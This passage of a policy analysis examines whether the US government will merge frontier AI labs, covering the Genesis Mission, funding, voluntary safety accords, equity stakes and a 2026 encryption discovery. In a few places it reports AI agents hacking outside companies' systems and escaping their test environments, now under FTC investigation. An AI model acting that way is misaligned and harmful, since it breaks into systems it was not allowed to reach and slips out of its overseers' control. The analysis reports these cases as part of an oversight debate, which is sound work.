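| August 21 | Try to demonstrate a working platform on one challenge | The department showed a video on July 22 |
| November 24 | Send the President a first annual report | The department published a fact sheet that day |

Most of these tasks were internal paperwork, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials finished on time. The Department of Energy (2026) announced its challenges 20 days after the January date, but may still have been on time. Wright only had to send Kratsios a list by the January date, and Kratsios had another 30 days to expand it.

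The August deadline was the hardest, but officials showed the platform a month early, at a summit in Washington, after several delays and false starts that day. The demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Besides the gateway, the video featured simulation agents, the laboratories' datasets and a way for scientists to connect their own tools. Users from any partner institution could reach all of this with one login, which an official at Oak Ridge said had taken months of technical and administrative work. The video is weak evidence that the platform works, and better evidence will come from the research teams that are getting access to it.

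The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions by October. One, GridFM 2.0, is meant to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours, so planners can see which new lines would help most. Most teams are small. A first-phase team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show that AI gives it a real advantage. If it succeeds, it can compete for a second-phase award of $6 million to $15 million over three years.

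The department's main milestones so far are launches, partnerships and a new computer. After one year it is too early to hold this against the project, because most of the small teams won't finish until 2027. Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor", and its goal is to double the productivity of American science in that time. An official who expected superintelligence by 2030, as Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay, would presumably plan on a shorter schedule.

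### How much of the money is new?

On July 22, 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion for Genesis, the combined commitment of more than 15 federal agencies. At the same summit, the Energy Department announced awards totaling about $250 million to 278 research teams.

Much of it isn't new money either. Kratsios told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and overall federal spending on research was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). An agency that spends part of a shrinking budget on AI has to take that money from something else. Some of the total also depended on the fiscal 2027 budget, which Congress hadn't passed. Skinner reports that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion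 in fiscal 2027, which is about 30% of the $5 billion if both amounts count toward it.

The order itself provided no funding, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out at the time. The Department of Energy's first awards, worth over $320 million in December 2025, came from that year's tax law and money Congress had already given the department, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million to research teams and received more than 5,000 submissions. It ended up promising about $400 million, including $159 million for large teams in October, according to Graham (2026) in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

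Those October awards were part of a White House package of science initiatives worth over $6 billion. It included the companies' $2.4 billion, $1 billion from Georgia's state government, universities and industry for scientific computing in the state, and plans for automated laboratories. The companies' contribution, which had grown to $2.5 billion by November, is the clearest case of resources that American scientists wouldn't otherwise have had. But most of it is credits and equipment rather than cash, so Gil can't use that part to hire people or clean up old data.

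The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In early December the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the Mission's impact. He has also denied reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

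If the agencies and companies keep all their promises, Genesis will have about $7.5 billion, spread over several years. OpenAI alone committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Matching the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would cost about $130 billion a year.

### Could Genesis grow into a single project?

The Energy Department's capacity for secret work may matter more than its money, because a merged project would bring its own funding. The five labs already have the chips, but they lack a place that foreign spies can't get into, people with security clearances, and officials who know how to work with them. The department has all three. Its laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have designed nuclear weapons for decades, and most of its secrecy system was inherited from the Manhattan Project. In 2025 it also chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, as places where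 companies could build AI data centers.

If the President learned in 2027 that China had stolen a frontier model, and decided within a week to move all advanced training to a secure site, the Department of Energy could probably provide one faster than any other civilian agency. It could build on its agreements with four of the five labs, its system for vetting outsiders, and software that already connects several companies' models to federal computers. Even its promise to be architecture-agnostic could help, since scientists whose tools worked with any model could keep working if the government chose one model and retired the rest.

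The order wouldn't prevent the Genesis Mission from pursuing AGI. In it, Trump calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and requires the platform to support large-scale model training. The mission's list of challenges had grown to 33 by November. Wright must review the list each year in light of "emerging national needs", and he could add AGI to it without a new order.

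Some of the department's work is already heading in that direction. The 2025 tax law gave it $150 million, partly to start developing "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering, and its March slides list a team called "AI Self Improvement". The department hasn't said exactly what that team does. The phrase could mean a model that learns from its own chemistry experiments, which is very different from one that designs its successor, though the techniques may overlap. Genesis's military work is also growing. The Pentagon's planned contribution rises more than sixfold in a year, and one of the challenges announced in July is to speed up the design of weapons components, including nuclear ones.

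This is a good argument that the department could host a merged project, but weaker evidence that Genesis will become one. Gil's machines couldn't train a frontier model that competed with the labs' own, so the project would still need the labs' chips. The order applies only as far as existing law and appropriations allow, so it gives the President no new way to take those chips or make the labs' owners agree to a merger. The memorandum that lets OpenAI donate credits would also be a weak basis for taking over the company.

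Genesis is also built for openness, and a guarded AGI project needs nearly the opposite. Its platform is meant to give thousands of people at hundreds of institutions easy access to powerful models, and the order also calls for student researchers and international partners. In June 2026 the department agreed to a $1 billion partnership with Japan (Smith, 2026, *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*). To stop a determined state from stealing model weights, RAND advises keeping them on an isolated network. A president who wanted that would do better to start with the weapons laboratories and leave out the shared platform.

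If the department added a challenge to build a general-purpose model, that would be much stronger evidence of a change than another billion dollars in credits. So would a frontier lab agreeing to train its next main model at a federal site, under federal guards. Even then, the other labs could keep training their own models, and the government would need a separate reason and a separate legal power to stop them.

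## Is partnership likelier than a merger?

Some supporters of a merger think the government will eventually have both a reason to merge the labs and the power to do it, whatever anyone recommends. If so, it would be better to design a good single project now than to accept a hurried one in a crisis. Forethought agrees that this would be better if a merger were inevitable, but doesn't think it is. Believing that a merger is inevitable could also help cause one, because people who believe it will plan for a single project and neglect the rules that would make several projects safer.

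### Three arguments for inevitability

One argument is that training runs keep getting more expensive, so eventually only one project may be able to afford them. Forethought accepts that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If customers spend R dollars a year on frontier AI, and a lab must spend C dollars a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support about R/C labs. With total revenue of $300 billion and costs of $100 billion per lab, three labs could break even. If costs rose to $160 billion per lab and revenue didn't change, only one could.

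Revenue currently seems to be growing faster than costs. Quadrupling compute every year means slightly more than doubling spending, while Anthropic's annualized revenue rose almost sixfold between February and October 2026. That pace won't last, but while anything like it continues, the market can support more labs.

The formula is slightly biased toward competition, since rivals cut prices and so earn less in total than a monopoly would. Forethought points out that competition might produce enough innovation to pay for the duplicated work, that markets don't always settle on the cheapest arrangement, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies. Even if costs did eliminate all but one lab, the survivor would be an ordinary private monopoly. The government might then want to control it, but there would be no other lab to merge it with.

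Another argument is that one lab will automate its research first and pull so far ahead that the others stop mattering. Forethought shares this worry and thinks its proposed rules for overseeing a leading lab and sharing its models could make the risk very low, but no American law requires these measures yet. The better evidence against a runaway leader is that the labs are still close. Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart in October's rankings, and the next month both proved the same famous conjecture on the same day.

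The most serious argument is that officials will take AI over for national security reasons, because they won't leave a technology this dangerous to private companies. Forethought replies that officials can get heavily involved through contracts and partnerships instead. In 2026 the government had several occasions to choose between a takeover and partnership.

### Control without ownership

The research group Convergence Analysis described a middle path in *Soft nationalization*, published in August 2024. It expected the government to adopt more and more separate policy measures as its security worries grew, until it was hard to tell regulation from nationalization. The government would take full ownership only as a last resort. In a reply to a reader, one of the group's researchers said that owning frontier AI isn't the same as controlling it, and that the government probably wants only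 certain kinds of control. For instance, officials wouldn't need to run a company's business to take a dangerous model off the market.

This describes 2026 well. The government threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, asked it to limit access to Mythos, and used export controls to block foreigners from the company's newest models. The government also acted less visibly. Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration kept confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked him to publish the framework in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objecting to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to frontier AI.

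The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications, seems to have gone further. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models, so some may be the ones in the public disputes with Anthropic.

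The prediction of soft nationalization is almost as hard to disprove as Aschenbrenner's claim that the state would get involved "in one form or another". But Convergence Analysis also predicted that officials would try less drastic measures before a takeover, and so far they have. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Covid suggested a sudden jump to drastic action, which hasn't happened.

Some dangers of a merger remain even if the labs stay separate. If a few officials see all the best models early and decide in secret which ones the public gets, they have some of the power that Forethought feared a single project would give them. But they can't easily build a model themselves, and five companies know what they have been asked to withhold.

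### The Accord and the task force

The most public step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was very mild. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In the one-page agreement, the companies promised to try to keep their AI from hacking "in unintended ways" and to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether the systems work as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

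Basu summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. On the day they signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which weakens the case for self-policing. The Accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

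Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign the voluntary pact. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from these two companies, so a merger would depend on Microsoft's and Amazon's cooperation.

A few days later Trump chose four officials to lead what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, and their job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, including power providers and churches. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out that the body has no budget and no legal authority. It adopted a charter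 in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

Some of its members have real powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. The FTC would also help decide whether to challenge a merger of the labs in court. Clayton oversees the NSA, which VandeHei thinks almost certainly helped him get the job. So officials could use the task force to coordinate serious pressure on the labs, even though it can't order the labs to do anything.

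The Accord originally had no dates. The task force met the six signatories on December 3 and they agreed on some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
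| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

This is progress, since a company that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day will be embarrassed. But the promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also "internal", so the six companies could apparently each use a different one and still meet the January date. A supporter of a merger could fairly object that a company would be free to ignore an alarming finding. But Congress could fix that without merging the labs, by making the audits compulsory and giving somebody the power to act on them.

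President Trump's good relations with the owners of AI companies also make him more likely, for now, to negotiate with them than to take their companies away. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million.

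### Would government shares bring a merger closer?

On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal at the time, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out of the plan, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI reportedly offered 5%, which would be worth about $70 billion at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking in September.

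A Treasury that owned 5% of each lab couldn't pool their resources by moving chips from one to another, but common ownership might make the labs compete less. Suppose OpenAI could release a model three months early, which would raise its own profits by $10 billion and cut its rivals' profits by $12 billion. An investor with 5% of OpenAI alone would gain $500 million, but one with 5% of every lab would also lose $600 million on the others, and would prefer OpenAI to wait. If enough of OpenAI's shareholders were in that position, its executives might delay the release.

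Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated in 2018 that shared investors had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, but others who reexamined the airline data found no effect. Google has owned part of Anthropic for years, and the two still compete hard. A 5% government stake would probably do very little to slow a race.

The stake could do more to change how the government behaves. If the Treasury held $70 billion of OpenAI shares and a safety order cut the company's value by a quarter, the Treasury would lose $17.5 billion. A responsible official should issue the order anyway, but the potential loss gives the government a reason to go easy on the companies it oversees. A stake without votes would be worse in this respect than no stake, because the government would share in the profits from racing without having any say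 over it.

R Street's *The United States must reject government control of artificial intelligence* criticizes both equity stakes and outright ownership for assuming that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralized experiments. But the two have very different effects on competition, because a small passive stake leaves the experiments decentralized and full ownership might not.

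### Calls for public ownership

Ackerman wants the government to own the AI companies because he doesn't trust "oligarchs" with a weapon of mass destruction. He begins with the threshold at which Anthropic thinks regulators should block a model's release, which he says is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. He sarcastically presents this as permission to harm up to 50. That isn't quite fair, since a threshold for a step as drastic as blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. But it is reasonable to ask why a company with a product to sell should have much influence over the threshold.

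His argument is about who owns the labs, and he gives no particular reason to combine them. A government that bought all five could leave them competing, much as some countries have owned several rival banks. Government ownership would also give whoever is president control of the weapon, so another owner, such as an independent public trust, might suit his purpose better.

In an August 2026 Guardian article, as described by InternetUA, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the United States should consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies can't survive in the market, because the labs would still be valuable to the public. Their explanation of how the labs might fail is also an argument against optimism about R/C. A frontier model is very expensive and may be out of date within months, and Chinese open models only a few months behind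 give customers a cheap or free alternative. Revenue per model could therefore fall while costs keep rising.

A government rescue of failing labs is a more plausible route to a merger than anything politicians suggested in 2026. The owners of a failing lab would want to sell, and the price could be far below the trillions a purchase would cost today. A government that had rescued two labs would also struggle to justify paying for two training programs. Congress created Conrail from bankrupt railroads in a similar way.

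But a private company would probably buy a failing lab before the government rescued it. Google or Microsoft could take over the lab's staff and leases without an act of Congress, and antitrust authorities are more lenient when the alternative is closure. A rescue has also become less likely since the article appeared, at least for Anthropic, which went public in November.

### Rivals that found the same weakness

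The encryption discovery of late 2026 is the best example so far of rival labs and the government coordinating over something dangerous. Most internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, so anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read messages or forge digital signatures.

VandeHei reports that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They hadn't broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it isn't clear whether all of them did.

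The public part lasted about a week:

- On November 30 Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.
- On December 2 the NSA called for an immediate switch to those newer standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight companies supported the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They included Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon.
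- On December 3 the task force discussed the discoveries at its meeting about the Accord. The government's assessment was that they presented no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post.
- On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some older encryption.

In the last of these statements, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their most capable models. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and moved their own switch to the newer standards up to the first half of 2027.

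None of this required a merger. The companies coordinated their announcement and their advice to everyone else, but there is no sign that they shared how they found the weaknesses. They also did not agree to stop competing at anything. The history of pooling would suggest this pattern, with rivals cooperating on security but keeping their methods to themselves.

Having two labs was even useful. When two teams separately find the same kind of weakness within months, a third team, perhaps in China, can probably find it too. That is a strong reason to hurry the switch rather than rely on secrecy. If a single national project had made the discovery, officials would have had less evidence that others were close. The NSA might also have been tempted to keep the discovery secret, because part of its job is breaking codes.

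The coordination was far from perfect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how mixed messages early in the week left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, and how the price of Bitcoin plunged. A single project with one spokesperson might have avoided that. It would have been more worrying if a lab had ignored the request to pause, because outsiders might not have known.

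### Could the discovery lead to a merger anyway?

The discovery gives the government a new reason to take control. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worry that China could steal the work from labs that manage their own security. The discovery also makes pooled compute more attractive, because the labs think that enough of it might break encryption, which a spy agency would value more than a small improvement in chatbots.

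The NSA is already considering "sweeping restrictions" on AI-powered cryptography work, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the options include requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limiting commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

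Such rules may be hard to keep narrow. Finding a shortcut in encryption largely requires the ability to do difficult mathematics, and the labs can't easily train a model to have one ability without the other. A researcher without a clearance might ask an internal model to improve a method for factoring large numbers, a classic problem in number theory that a lot of encryption depends on. The lab could make the model refuse, but that would block some legitimate mathematics, and the lab couldn't be sure the refusal would hold. The NSA might then decide that everyone with access to the unrestricted model needs a clearance. If the same happened with biology and hacking, most work on frontier models would become classified.

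The government could give security clearances to a team at each lab without merging the labs, as it does with engineers at competing defense companies. It could also borrow the labs' chips for one code-breaking job and then return them. Clearances would lead to a merger only if officials decided that five secure sites were too many, or if some labs had too many foreign researchers to operate under the rules.

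There is also a practical argument against a takeover. The remedy for weak encryption is for banks, hospitals, software companies and everyone else to replace it, and merging five AI labs wouldn't speed that up. The two companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but they each found weaknesses separately, which supports it.

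### How likely is a merger?

Forethought calls centralization plausible but gives no probability. Opinion polls offer only indirect evidence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, which didn't ask about nationalization, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. These results suggest that voters would accept much more government control, but it would be hard to win their support for a merger meant to speed up development.

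Breaking the question into steps makes disagreements easier to see. For the labs to merge by the end of 2028, a shock would first have to convince officials that oversight wasn't enough. Officials would then have to choose a merger over imposing tougher orders on separate labs. Finally, the owners would have to agree or Congress would have to force them. With illustrative chances of 50%, 20% and 40% for these steps, the chance of a merger would be 4%. Raising the second figure to 80% would make it 16%. A big enough shock would raise all three chances at once.

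The events of 2026 are mostly evidence about the middle step. Officials were alarmed about Mythos, then about foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, and then about encryption. Each time, they chose a measure aimed at that problem, and the labs kept competing. These three cases make a partnership, with the government increasingly compelling the labs, look considerably more likely than a merger over the next few years, though they don't prove much about how officials would react to a real catastrophe.

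According to the Cairo Review, whether governments take total control will depend on how each one perceives the risks and on leaps in AI development. Outsiders can't observe officials' perceptions directly, but they can watch for the signs in this table.

| What to watch | Would suggest continued partnership | Would suggest a merger |
|---|---|---|
| The Accord | The companies hire auditors on time, and Congress later makes audits compulsory | The government gives one body the power to decide what every lab trains |
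| Cryptography rules | The NSA clears teams at several labs | The NSA clears only one lab, or moves everyone to one site |
| Antitrust | Officials approve an agreement limited to safety and security | Congress debates an exemption for combining the labs |
| Government shares | Small stakes without control | Officials use their votes to close a lab's training program |
| A lab in financial trouble | A private company buys it | The government rescues two labs and gives them one board |
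| New models | Each lab keeps training its own | A leading lab stops and builds on a rival's model |

The last row is the most informative, because a lab that stops training its own models soon loses the ability to start again. Larger defense contracts would be weak evidence, since they fit either path. Another speech comparing AI with the Manhattan Project would also be weak evidence. The first dates to check are December 31 and January 31, though hiring auditors on time is very easy, so it would show little even if six companies did it.
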